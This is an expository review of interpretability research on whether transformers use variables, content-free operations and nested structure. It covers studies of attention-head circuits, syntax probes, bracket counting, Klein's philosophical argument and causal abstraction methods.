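1. *From token to variable.* At the second "iac", a symbol abstraction head compares the token with the earlier ones in its line and finds a match in first place. Attention heads often copy the identity of the token they attend to, but this one mainly copies its place in the line. The result stands for A, whatever A happens to be. The same thing happens at the second "ptest".
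2. *From variables to the next variable.* At the end of the prompt, a symbolic induction head attends to the last item of each finished line and brings over the variable stored there. Both lines ended in A, so the head predicts A.
3. *From variable back to token.* A retrieval head uses A as a pointer. It attends to the first item of the unfinished line and copies "ks".

To find these heads, the researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts and copied the outputs of heads from one run into the other:

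| Prompt | Finished lines | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Different pattern, same answer | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Same pattern, different answer | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The second prompt follows the pattern A B B, and its answer is also "ks". If a head encodes only the token "ks", copying it from this prompt into the original should therefore change nothing. If the head encodes a variable, the copy replaces A with B, and the model should complete the original prompt with that prompt's second item, "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. The third prompt keeps the variable the same and changes the token, which should affect only retrieval heads.

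Few heads passed these tests, and the three types appeared in early, middle and late layers, in the order the proposal predicts. Each head's score is how far it moved the model from "ks" towards "ixe", measured in logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities). The highest scores for single heads were roughly 0.5 to 1.2, which is in the predicted direction but often too small to change a confident answer. Removing heads had a larger effect. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero when the researchers removed the high-scoring heads first, but when they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, it fell to zero only after almost all the heads were gone.

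To check whether the code for A depends on the particular tokens, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish the two patterns from these heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts that shared no tokens with the training prompts. The probe was right 98.6% of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. The outputs also contain some information about the particular tokens, especially in the first stage. This doesn't violate the third requirement, as long as the operation doesn't use that information.

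However, calling A and B "variables" may overstate what these prompts can show. In a line like "ks ixe", A is the first item and B the second, so a model that only had codes for "copy the first item" and "copy the second item" would pass every test described so far. Yang and colleagues propose that the first stage records positions. When they tried longer patterns such as A B C B, the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads also reflected an item's position in its line better than they reflected the variable before it. A code for position is still independent of content, but it is more limited than a variable in algebra, which can appear anywhere in a formula.

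The researchers tested 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had all three types of head and did the task nearly perfectly with ten examples in the prompt. The older GPT-2 models did badly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, which supports the idea that the first stage, symbol abstraction, matters.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in Llama-3.1-70B on two harder tasks. One consists of letter-string analogies, such as turning "i j k" into "i j l" and then doing the same to "w x y". The retrieval heads seem to fetch a letter, and later blocks of ordinary units then replace it with its successor. A classical program would also need a content-specific step at this point, because the arrangement of the letters doesn't determine that z follows y. The other task is to give synonyms or antonyms. Success at it is poor evidence for content-free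 operations, because a word's antonym depends on its meaning.

### Applying a function defined in the prompt

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a transformer small enough for them to trace an operation from beginning to end. Two encoder layers process the problem and two decoder layers write the answer, with eight attention heads of each kind per layer. The design comes from earlier work in which a similar network generalized much as people do on some problems, though not on others. Each problem defines a small language of its own, for example:

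A = red, B = blue, D = pink, B S D = pink blue pink. What is A S B?

The answer is "blue red blue". In this problem S is a function that takes the symbols on either side of it and outputs the colour of the second, then the first, then the second again. In the next problem S might follow a different rule or be the name of a colour, so the network can't store the meaning of S in its weights. After training on 10,000 problems, the network solved 94% of 2,000 new ones. Some of the individual definitions had appeared in training, but never in the same combination.

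The circuit works in three steps. The function symbol always comes second, so the arguments are in places 1 and 3.

1. *Unbind.* In the definition B S D = pink blue pink, attention heads link each colour on the right to the place of its symbol on the left. Pink is D's colour and D is in place 3, while blue is B's colour and B is in place 1. The output thus becomes 3, 1, 3.
2. *Rebind.* In the question A S B, the symbol A is in place 1 and B is in place 3. Other heads pass these places on to the colours, so that red now carries a 1 and blue a 3.
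3. *Produce.* The decoder goes through 3, 1, 3 in order and each time outputs the colour that carries the same number, which gives blue, red, blue.

To test whether the network relies on these numbers, Tang and colleagues left the first step unchanged and swapped the numbers in the second, so that red carried the 3 and blue the 1. The main output head's attention then moved to the other colour, as predicted. Random shuffles of the position information did not do this. But accuracy fell only to 76%, which they attribute to other heads that do similar jobs and that the swap did not fully control. Removing any single head also did little harm. The three steps therefore describe one route to the answer well, but the network has others that nobody has traced in as much detail.

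The circuit doesn't need a representation of what S means, such as a single vector that stores "second, first, second" and is applied to the question. The researchers trained linear probes to identify the function from the network's states at every position, and the probes did no better than chance, although they could have missed a more complicated code. The circuit has a 3 at the first "pink", a 1 at "blue" and a 3 at the second "pink". Together these numbers determine what S does, but the decoder uses them one at a time.

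This is evidence that the third requirement is met. The steps are the same for every function of this kind and for all the colours, because they depend only on position. The network also resembles an interpreter, a classical program that reads instructions from memory and carries them out. The general procedure is in the network's weights, and the particular rule is in the prompt.

The circuit depends on the order of the symbols. When the researchers wrote S A B in place of A S B, accuracy dropped to chance, because the network treats whatever comes second as the function. This is sensitivity to form rather than content. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine, which copies what stands to the left of the "&", would also go wrong if somebody moved the "&" to the front. A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only nine symbols and six colours, all familiar from training, so it doesn't show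 what the circuit would do with a new one. A deeper network, trained on functions with up to five arguments, reached 96% accuracy and had a similar circuit.

### Three kinds of reuse

A network might use one content-free operation for one task and an unrelated one for another. Researchers often report that networks reuse mechanisms, but "reuse" can mean at least three things.

- *The same component is active.* For example, one attention head contributes to the answer in both tasks.
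- *The network performs the same computation.* Both tasks go through the same steps, whichever components carry them out.
- *The same representation recurs as a part.* For example, both tasks involve the same vector for the number 17, and later steps treat it in the same way.

Using the same component for different inputs doesn't imply performing the same operation, because a component can do different things with different inputs. Different components can also perform the same operation, just as two computers with different chips can run the same program. Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that either the components or the operations are the same. Grant et al. (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that recurrent networks can develop graded variables for number, whereas shallow transformers learn very different solutions that don't rely on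 a running state.

Some of the best-known evidence of reuse comes from function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2024. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for a task, such as giving antonyms. When they inserted the average into a prompt whose examples had scrambled answers, the model tended to perform the task anyway. A single vector can therefore carry an operation from one prompt to another, whereas the network in *Circuit explained* uses no such vector. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors are largely the same ones they call symbolic induction heads (the two sets of scores correlated at 0.86), so in the pattern task a function vector may amount to the predicted variable.

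The evidence may show only that inserting the function vector works, even though the vector looks like a recurring representation. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites a finding that function vectors can change a model's behaviour even when they differ between prompt formats. The paper therefore distinguishes whether an intervention works, whether it works again on new data, and whether the representation is invariant, which neither of the first two results establishes.

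Another early approach was to look for operations in the weights. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained image networks to find the odd one out among four pictures. In the other three pictures, one shape was inside another and touching it. The researchers then searched each network for a subset of weights that could judge "inside" but not "touching", and checked whether removing it harmed the first judgement more than the second. They applied the same method to a language model trained on grammatical agreement. Many networks had separate subnetworks, though most did not divide the task perfectly. This is evidence that networks break a task into parts, but the study did not test whether they reuse those parts in other tasks, because each network learned only one.

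*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how language models learn "off-by-one addition" from examples such as 1 + 1 = 3. The models seem to do the ordinary sum first and then apply the extra step that they have inferred from the examples. The attention heads responsible for the extra step also contribute to a cipher task and to addition in base 8. These heads may well perform the same computation in all three tasks, if they pass on an adjustment inferred from the examples in each case, but the overlap alone doesn't establish this.

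Yang and colleagues found almost the opposite, with different heads carrying out similar stages. Retrieval heads' scores on the A B A patterns correlated at 0.43 with their scores on letter strings and at −0.10 with their scores on word pairs. Even within the word pairs, symbolic induction heads' scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so the heads that mattered for one tended not to matter for the other. If the model has a general method of completing patterns, it seems to have learned several separate versions of it.

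### Adding numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, provide a case where all three kinds of reuse occur together. They trained a tiny transformer, with two layers and one attention head in each, on problems like

c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?

The answer is 36. Addition is modulo 59, so 40 + 30 = 11. Other problems had two variables, or only numbers, as in 17 + 19.

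The researchers excluded about 30% of the 59 × 59 possible pairs from training in every form. For example, if they left out 1 + 3, they also left out c + 3 whenever c was 1. Some variables also never appeared in one of the two operand positions during training. The trained transformer got 99.4% of the excluded sums right and 99.6% of the problems with variables in new positions.

It solves them by fetching the numbers first and then adding. In the first layer, each number in the list of assignments picks up the name of its variable, so the vector at "17" now also contains "b". The final "=" picks up the operands, b and 19. In the second layer, the head at "=" matches the two copies of "b" and brings over 17, along with 19. A block of 512 ordinary units then receives the sum of a vector for 17 and a vector for 19, and computes the answer. Before their nonlinear step, these units follow waves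 of the form

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β),

where n and m are the two numbers, k is the frequency of the wave, and α and β shift it. Each wave repeats after 59, which is why the sums wrap round correctly.

The transformer has only one block of ordinary units, so the fact that this block is active for both variables and plain numbers is little evidence that it reuses an operation. Some units could still handle numbers fetched for variables while others handle numbers written in the sum itself. Exoo and colleagues therefore compared the vectors that enter the block when the same sum comes with and without variables. The vectors were almost identical, so the block must be performing the same computation on them. The researchers also skipped the attention heads' selection of numbers and gave the block the sum of two number vectors directly. It was right for 99.94% of all pairs, failing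 on about two out of 3,481.

The vector for 17 is therefore a part in a fairly demanding sense. It reaches the adder in the same form regardless of its route, and the adder uses it in the same way. Fetching a variable's value is a content-free operation, because it works the same way whatever the value is. The addition is not a structure-sensitive operation, because its result depends on which numbers go in.

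The order of learning helps explain the reuse. The transformer learned to add plain numbers within its first 5,000 training steps, and only then learned to look up variables. Once an adder is in place, training can reduce the error on a problem like b + 19, where b is 17, by routing the 17 to that adder. Exoo and colleagues derived this for a simplified version of the transformer, in which the first correction mainly strengthens attention between matching variable names.

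But a shared adder didn't guarantee systematic behaviour. For thousands of steps after the transformer could look up variables in general, it failed completely when b appeared in an operand position where it had never appeared in training. The first layer attended less to b than to other variables, so the right number never reached the adder. The failure disappeared between about steps 14,500 and 16,000, and in a second training run a different variable caused it. The fifth requirement is that one ability bring the other with it. Here it eventually did, but for a long time the transformer had all the operations it needed and couldn't apply them to b in that position.

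### One routing mechanism for many contexts

Language models also have to keep track of which facts belong to which context. Given "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", a model has to use the right colour for each context. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines whether models handle paintings, beliefs, memories and hypothetical situations by the same mechanism. Formal theories of meaning usually treat these contexts differently because the contexts permit different inferences, but the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats them all as products of one operation.

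The researchers trained a procedure on one kind of context to find a few directions in the model's vectors that control which colour it uses. Swapping the part of the vector along these directions between two prompts makes the model switch from the real colour to the other one, or back. They then tested the same directions on other kinds of context without further training. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as on the original kind of context. The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. All three exceeded the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance, though Qwen and Falcon did so only narrowly. Directions trained on contexts about the past also worked on contexts about the future.

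A similar code selects the context in each case, but the components that act on it are less uniform. In every model, the eight attention heads that contributed most to outputting the colour in the painting were entirely different from the eight for the colour in reality. With off-by-one addition, by contrast, the evidence for reuse came from the heads.

It is less clear what the shared code represents. All the main transfer tests contrast some context with reality, so the directions could mean only "not the real one", without distinguishing a painting from a belief. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the codes for two such contexts are separate. They did compare Alice's past beliefs with her present ones. The code for the colour was largely the same in both, but each kind of belief had its own routing code, and changing one routing code had no effect on the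 other. The model might build the code for past belief out of reusable codes for "past" and "belief", or that code might be a new primitive, like the unanalyzed John-as-subject that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. Steele and colleagues point out that their method can't determine which.

Another of their experiments is a problem for the idea that a colour is a single part that any operation can use. They gave models the rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, they found directions that always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object. Other directions always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. If both operations read the same representation of the colour, changing it should have affected both. The model seems to have separate codes for reporting the colour and for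 applying the rule. The separation was much weaker in Falcon3-3B, where changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time.

### What the third requirement needs

The third requirement is that the network perform the same computation whatever the fillers are. Within a task, this is the second of the three kinds of reuse. The network doesn't have to perform the computation in other tasks. A machine that could only infer A from A&B would meet the requirement, provided it could do so for every A and B. Reuse across tasks matters more for systematicity, since Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by saying that one operation performs many inferences.

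It also doesn't matter whether one component or several carry out the operation, because a classical computer can run the same routine on any of its processors. The requirement excludes having a separate device for each filler, like the pairs of nodes in Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network. Llama-3.1-70B could hardly have a separate device for each token in the pattern task, because it has only 5,120 attention heads for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, and the successful heads handled random tokens.

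The third kind of reuse, in which a representation recurs as a part, is necessary only to a limited extent: an operation can respond to an arrangement only if the code for the arrangement stays the same when the fillers change. The probe that worked on entirely new tokens is good evidence of this for A and B, and so is the position swap for places 1 and 3. The second requirement covers whether each filler also has a single code that recurs everywhere. The number 17 meets that requirement well, but the colours in Qwen meet it poorly.

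By this standard, trained networks have some operations that meet the third requirement, at least approximately. They can compare, fetch and reorder items without relying on what the items are. But Yang and colleagues note that language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same, so these operations don't make their reasoning as a whole independent of content. The operations also suit attention heads particularly well, since they consist mostly of matching and copying. The items in these experiments were nearly always single tokens, colours or numbers, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for "&" has to work just as well when A is a complex expression with an "&" of its own.

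## Do networks represent and process nested structure?

The fourth requirement is that structures can nest. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine infers A from A&B. If A is itself C&D, the machine can apply the same rule again to infer C, so the rule works at every depth of nesting.

English subject-verb agreement works the same way. In "The keys that the man loses are rusty", the clause "the man loses" is nested inside the subject of the full sentence. Each verb agrees with its own subject, so "loses" is singular like "man", and "are" is plural like "keys", even though "man" is closer to "are".

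Brackets show nesting without the complications of meaning. A string of brackets is well nested if it is empty, a well-nested string inside a pair of brackets, or two well-nested strings in a row. By this definition, (())() is well nested, but )( is not, even though it has one bracket of each kind.

A network can classify many bracket strings correctly without checking whether they are well nested. *Patterning* (2026) describes training data in which every string is either well nested or has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network can sort these strings perfectly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Only strings like `)(`, which have equal totals but aren't well nested, would show which method it uses. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), small transformers can learn either rule, and those with attention heads that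 seemed to track depth tended to follow the nesting rule. Removing one type of head made the models follow that rule less, but removing another type made them follow it more, so a head whose attention matches the nesting isn't necessarily responsible for the model following the nesting rule.

### Trees in vector space

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) provided the best-known early evidence that networks represent nested syntax. Hewitt and Manning studied BERT and ELMo, which read text in both directions, and used trees that link each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet vanished", the path from "cabinet" to "vanished" goes through "to" and "keys", so they are three links apart in the tree even though they are next to each other in the sentence. "Keys" and "vanished" are one link apart.

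The probe looks for a matrix B that turns the vectors hᵢ and hⱼ of any two words into their distance in the tree:

d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ(B(hᵢ − hⱼ)).

To find the squared distance between two words, we subtract one vector from the other, multiply the difference by B, and add up the squares of the entries. Training adjusts B, which is the same for all sentences, to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of links between the words. Squared distances suit trees well. If each link moves the vector one unit in a new direction, at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words is exactly the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem.

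Using the best layer of BERT-large, the probe recovered 82.5% of the links in new sentences. Linking each word to the next would recover 48.9%, and a probe on a network with random weights recovered 59.8%. A second probe, which predicted each word's depth in the tree from the length of Bh, also did well. B needed no more than 64 to 128 dimensions, while the model's vectors have 1,024.

This shows that BERT's vectors contain a lot of information about the tree. It doesn't show that BERT has any state for the phrase "the keys to the cabinet", since the probe deals only with pairs of words. Nor does it show that BERT uses the information. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared syntax probes with models' performance on tests of grammar, and found that the probes' performance did not significantly predict the models'.

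### Changing the syntax

Later researchers intervened on the syntax directly. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model, chooses between "is" and "are" after "The key to the cabinet". They found that a small circuit is mostly responsible for this choice. Ten units at the subject pass on whether it is plural, one attention head carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight more units there affect the choice of verb. Nearly all of the head's contribution lies along a single direction.

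Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Swapping in activations from "The keys to the cabinet" had 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself. The researchers found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase. It had similar effects in sentences from Wikipedia and when a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, but it failed when they added an adverb.

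So the model has a mechanism for agreement that works across intervening material. The circuit shows how grammatical number gets from "key" to the verb, but not how the head selects "key" over "cabinet", which is the part that requires syntax. These tests also concern agreement across a clause, not within it. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the same head could in principle serve "loses" as well as "are", which would be worth checking.

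Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, came closer to testing whether one rule applies at every level. "I know who the man liked" can end there, because "who" is already the object of "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" needs another word. (Linguists call "who" a filler here, which has nothing to do with fillers and roles.) In Pythia models, the researchers trained a single direction a that controls whether the model expects an object. The intervention replaces a vector b with

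b + (s·a − b·a)a,

where s is the corresponding vector from the other sentence. This changes b only along a.

A direction trained on one construction also worked on others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". It worked less well when "who" became "what", which a purely structural rule wouldn't predict. Boguraev and colleagues then tried directions from simple sentences on ones with an extra clause, like "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". These worked at first, before the sentence showed that another clause was coming. Their effect dropped at "said", then recovered, and was clearly above chance at "liked". The researchers conclude that transfer between main and embedded clauses was not strong.

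I take the drop at "said" to be weak evidence against a general rule.

A classical parser would also be in a different state at that point, because it would not yet have assigned "who" a position in the sentence. The final verb is the fairer comparison, and the mechanism only partly carries over there.

Mechanisms of this kind aren't tied to particular words. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used the same method on four models and fifteen languages. Directions that controlled agreement or missing objects in one language also controlled them in others, with stronger effects between languages with similar syntax.

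### Counting brackets

Researchers have found a mechanism for closing brackets that clearly isn't general. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, which makes the circuits easier to trace. One task was to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if the list was inside another list.

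The circuit has a detector for opening brackets. One attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the circuit treats a long nested list like a flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that long lists would mislead the model. Long lists also misled ordinary transformers of similar ability.

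Larger models have trouble with depth too. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested seven models released between 2019 and 2023 on closing parentheses in code. All were at least 99% accurate when the answer was one or two parentheses. When it was four, CodeLlama-7b got 87% and Pythia-6.9b 83%, but the other five got 0% or 1%. Some of this drop may have little to do with nesting, because the answer was a single token made up of several parentheses, and the longer tokens may be rare in the training data.

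### Klein's argument

The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do Language Models Model?* (2025) that the transformer architecture doesn't process language the way people do, because its representations have the wrong format. In his sense, a representation's format depends on what one can do to it and what stays the same when one does. For example, a set has no order, a list has one, and a tree has more structure than a list.

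1. *Human language requires a format richer than a list.* Klein takes this from cognitive science, and in particular from Noam Chomsky's arguments in the 1950s that purely linear models can't account for syntax.
2. *The format that matters is that of the residual stream.* The weights are fixed after training, so the residual stream is where the computation on a particular sentence happens.
3. *A transformer's basic operations ignore order.* If every position can attend to every other, shuffling the input vectors just shuffles the output vectors in the same way: T(PX) = PT(X), where P is the shuffle. Word order gets in only because engineers add information about position to the input.
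4. *Language models add one restriction, which gives them a list and nothing more.* Each position can attend only to earlier ones. What the model does with the first n words is therefore the same whatever comes next. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun. But the vectors at "fish" are identical in both sentences, so the model can't go back and attach the later words to it, as building a tree seems to require.
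5. *So transformers can represent facts about structure without having structured representations.* A picture of a graph contains the same information as a graph in a computer's memory, but one can't do the same things with it.

Klein admits that step 4 isn't conclusive. A later position could hold the whole tree up to that point, but he sees no obvious mechanism for this and thinks it would require a lot of each position. He archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stood by the general argument.

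### Shortcuts

If transformers have only lists, how do they use language so well? Klein's answer draws on Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, which reads one symbol at a time and moves to a new state that depends on the old one:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ),

where q is the state, σ the symbol and δ the machine's rule. The obvious way for a network to imitate it is to use one layer per symbol. A *shortcut* gets the same states with far fewer layers. For example, to find out whether a light is on after a thousand inputs, each of which either flips the switch or leaves it alone, there is no need to follow the light through every step. One can count the flips and check whether the total is odd.

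Liu and colleagues proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length. The transformers they trained on a wide range of automata learned shortcuts, but these often failed on inputs longer than those in training.

Klein suggests that language models imitate an automaton that could produce their training text. A finite automaton can't track unlimited nesting, but it can handle any fixed depth by having a separate state for each sequence of open brackets. With two kinds of bracket and at most three levels, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 sequences. If a network gave these 15 states unrelated codes, it would process nested strings correctly without representing any of them as nested.

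Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, examined such shortcuts inside trained models. In their task, which resembles a shell game, the model reads up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and has to give their order after each one. They changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original vectors for part of the sequence at one layer to see which positions the answer still depended on.

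If the model followed the game step by step, each layer would deal with one more rearrangement. Instead, the stretch it had dealt with grew exponentially from layer to layer. This fits a method that combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃).

Seven rounds of combining cover 128 rearrangements. Some models used a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then combines rearrangements to find which of the remaining orders is correct. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned. Both methods worked on sequences up to roughly the length of those used in training, and accuracy fell steeply beyond that.

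The computation forms a tree, so transformers can learn to combine things hierarchically. But Klein says they lack a different kind of tree. Rearrangements give the same result however one groups them, so the model can group them by position. In language, the grouping affects the meaning. In "old men and women", for example, "old" could apply to just the men or to everyone. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use these methods on ordinary text.

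### Does the architecture rule out trees?

The weak point in Klein's argument is the step from his fourth premise to the claim that a transformer has at most a list. A classical parser could read a sentence word by word and save a copy of its current tree after each word. Adding a word wouldn't change the earlier copies, so the series of copies would have the same property that Klein attributes to language models, even though every item in it is a tree. Klein himself says that the sequence of states of any automaton has this property. The property therefore can't rule out trees, and his case depends on there being no plausible way for later positions to hold them.

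There is now some evidence that a network can record an earlier word's role in a later word's vector. McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with imitations. The best imitations encoded, at each word, all the preceding words and their roles, and the team's edits to these roles followed grammar and not just word order. Attention heads can move this information forward, as they do when a transformer passes a value along a chain of assignments. Although the vector at "fish" can't change, the vector at "rod" can record that "fish" was a verb.

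Klein's own account of formats gives a way to decide whether this is structure or, as he could argue, still only information about structure. He quotes a programming textbook, according to which any three procedures can implement pairs if one joins two items and the other two get the first and second items back, whatever the pair is made of. By that standard, a vector has the format of a pair if the network has operations that bind items and recover them reliably. Klein accepts that richer formats can be built out of simpler ones, so whether a transformer has trees depends on its learned operations, and the invariances of its architecture don't settle the question.

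### Depth and written steps

The architecture limits how much nesting a model can handle at once. To work out ((2 + 3) × 4) − 1, for example, the model has to add before it multiplies and multiply before it subtracts. With a fixed number of layers, it can do only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Different layers also have different weights, so a layer that has learned to add can't do an addition that comes up at a later layer.

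Shortcuts extend this limit but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited width and precision can't track rearrangements of five objects over arbitrarily long sequences. The proof assumes that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as complexity theorists generally believe. Evaluating nested logical formulas is equally hard, so the same limit applies. Some nested tasks are easier. For example, checking whether brackets of a single kind are balanced requires only counting.

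A network can reuse an operation by running the same layer repeatedly. *SMolLM* (2026) describes a tiny model that writes molecules as strings and runs one layer eight times for each token. Removing one attention head on the first pass raised bracket errors by 23 percentage points and left other errors unchanged. By the fourth pass, removing it made no difference. These results give no sign that the model used each pass for another level of nesting.

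Writing intermediate steps is a more powerful solution. If a model writes "2 + 3 = 5", then "5 × 4 = 20", then "20 − 1 = 19", each result becomes part of the input for the next step. The number of steps can then grow with the problem, and the same weights carry out each one. Liu and colleagues found that training transformers to write down intermediate states, and to attend mainly to recent ones, led them to learn the step-by-step method instead of a brittle shortcut.

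Written symbols are about as classical as symbols can be. "5 × 4" literally contains a "5", and a model that reads it can respond to how the symbols are arranged. Whether the symbols are constituents *inside the system* depends on what the system is. When a person does long division on paper, the digits are on the page, and nobody would infer that the person's thoughts have digits as parts. But a Turing machine consists of a finite control unit and a tape, and people count the symbols on the tape as the machine's own representations.

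A language model's text is like the tape because the model writes it, reads it back and can't do the longer computation without it. It seems reasonable to count the written symbols as constituents of the model and its text taken together, provided the model's later output depends on them. One could test this by changing the written 5 to a 6 and seeing whether the model then gets 24 and 23. But the written symbols don't give the network constituents within a single pass, and the network has to understand "The keys that the man loses are rusty" without writing out a parse.

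### Limits that people share

People also have trouble with nesting. Linguists traditionally distinguish competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, which also reflects limits such as memory. Some use this distinction to dismiss language models as mere models of performance. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this premature, partly because researchers can control how models learn and intervene on their internal states.

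Whether the fourth requirement is met depends on why the limit exists. With a pencil and some time, people can work out that in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", the girl hit the boy, the boy kissed the man and the man moved. This suggests that they have a general method but too little memory to use it quickly. Pythia-1b's mistakes also look somewhat human. At the end of training, they occurred when the noun nearest the verb differed in number from the subject, and people make similar mistakes with phrases like "the key to the cabinets".

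The bracket circuit, by contrast, fails on longer lists even when they are no more deeply nested, because averaging is not a general method for handling nesting. More layers or more memory wouldn't fix this. The steep drop in performance on the shell game just beyond the training length is harder to classify, because the model could have learned a method that is general in principle, but only for the positions it had seen.

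A transformer that writes out its steps can apply one operation at every level, much as a person can with a pencil. Within a single pass, there is much less evidence for the fourth requirement than for reusable fillers or content-free operations. Most experiments on syntax involve one embedded phrase or clause. Even in the most impressive edits, McCoy and colleagues moved a relative clause from the object to the subject by changing the role of each word in the clause separately. In a classical system, the clause would be a single filler that one could move as a unit, and the operations that work on "the man" would work on it too. A tensor product can represent such a filler, but nobody has yet shown that a language model has one.

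## Could interpretability methods find symbolic structure that is not there?

Much of the evidence for roles, binding and content-free rules comes from interventions. Researchers prefer them to probes because a probe can find information that a network never uses. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing letter-shaped blocks into a pond. With a sensitive enough instrument, someone might work out from the ripples which word the blocks spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. An intervention should be better evidence, but the researcher has to choose which part of the network's state to change and decide what the change means. A researcher with enough freedom in those choices could find almost any structure.

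### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction makes precise the idea that a network carries out an algorithm. The modern definition, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives it, starts with an *alignment*. This assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of the network's units, along with a map that translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. Groups can't overlap, and some units may belong to none. Together the maps translate any state of the network into a state of the algorithm. If τ is this translation, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when

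τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention τ(i)

for every input and every intervention on whole groups. In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the algorithm.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with an algorithm for "P and Q". It copies P into a variable V₁ and Q into V₂, and outputs "true" if both are true. Their network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and has two hidden units:

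h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

The obvious alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. We can test it by starting with the input where P is false and Q is true, then replacing V₁ with its value from the input where both are true. The algorithm then outputs "true". The matching replacement in the network changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. They add up to only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Under this alignment, the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of the network, even though the two always give the same output without interventions.

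The hidden units are just the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q.

If V₁ is paired with y₁ and V₂ with y₂, the same swap changes y₁ from 0 to 1, and the network answers "true". All the other swaps work too. The network already represented both variables, but no single unit was dedicated to either.

### Learning where to intervene

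In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher chooses an algorithm and how many rotated dimensions to assign to each of its variables. DAS then runs the network on two inputs, rotates both states, copies the chosen dimensions from one to the other, and rotates the result back. The algorithm determines the correct output after each swap, and training adjusts the rotation until the network produces that output. The network's own weights stay fixed. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that also learns how many dimensions to use.

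The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues got 100% when they compared a small network that judges whether (w = x) = (y = z) with an algorithm that first works out w = x and y = z separately. They also got 100% for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm's variable in that case was whether the first word entails the second.

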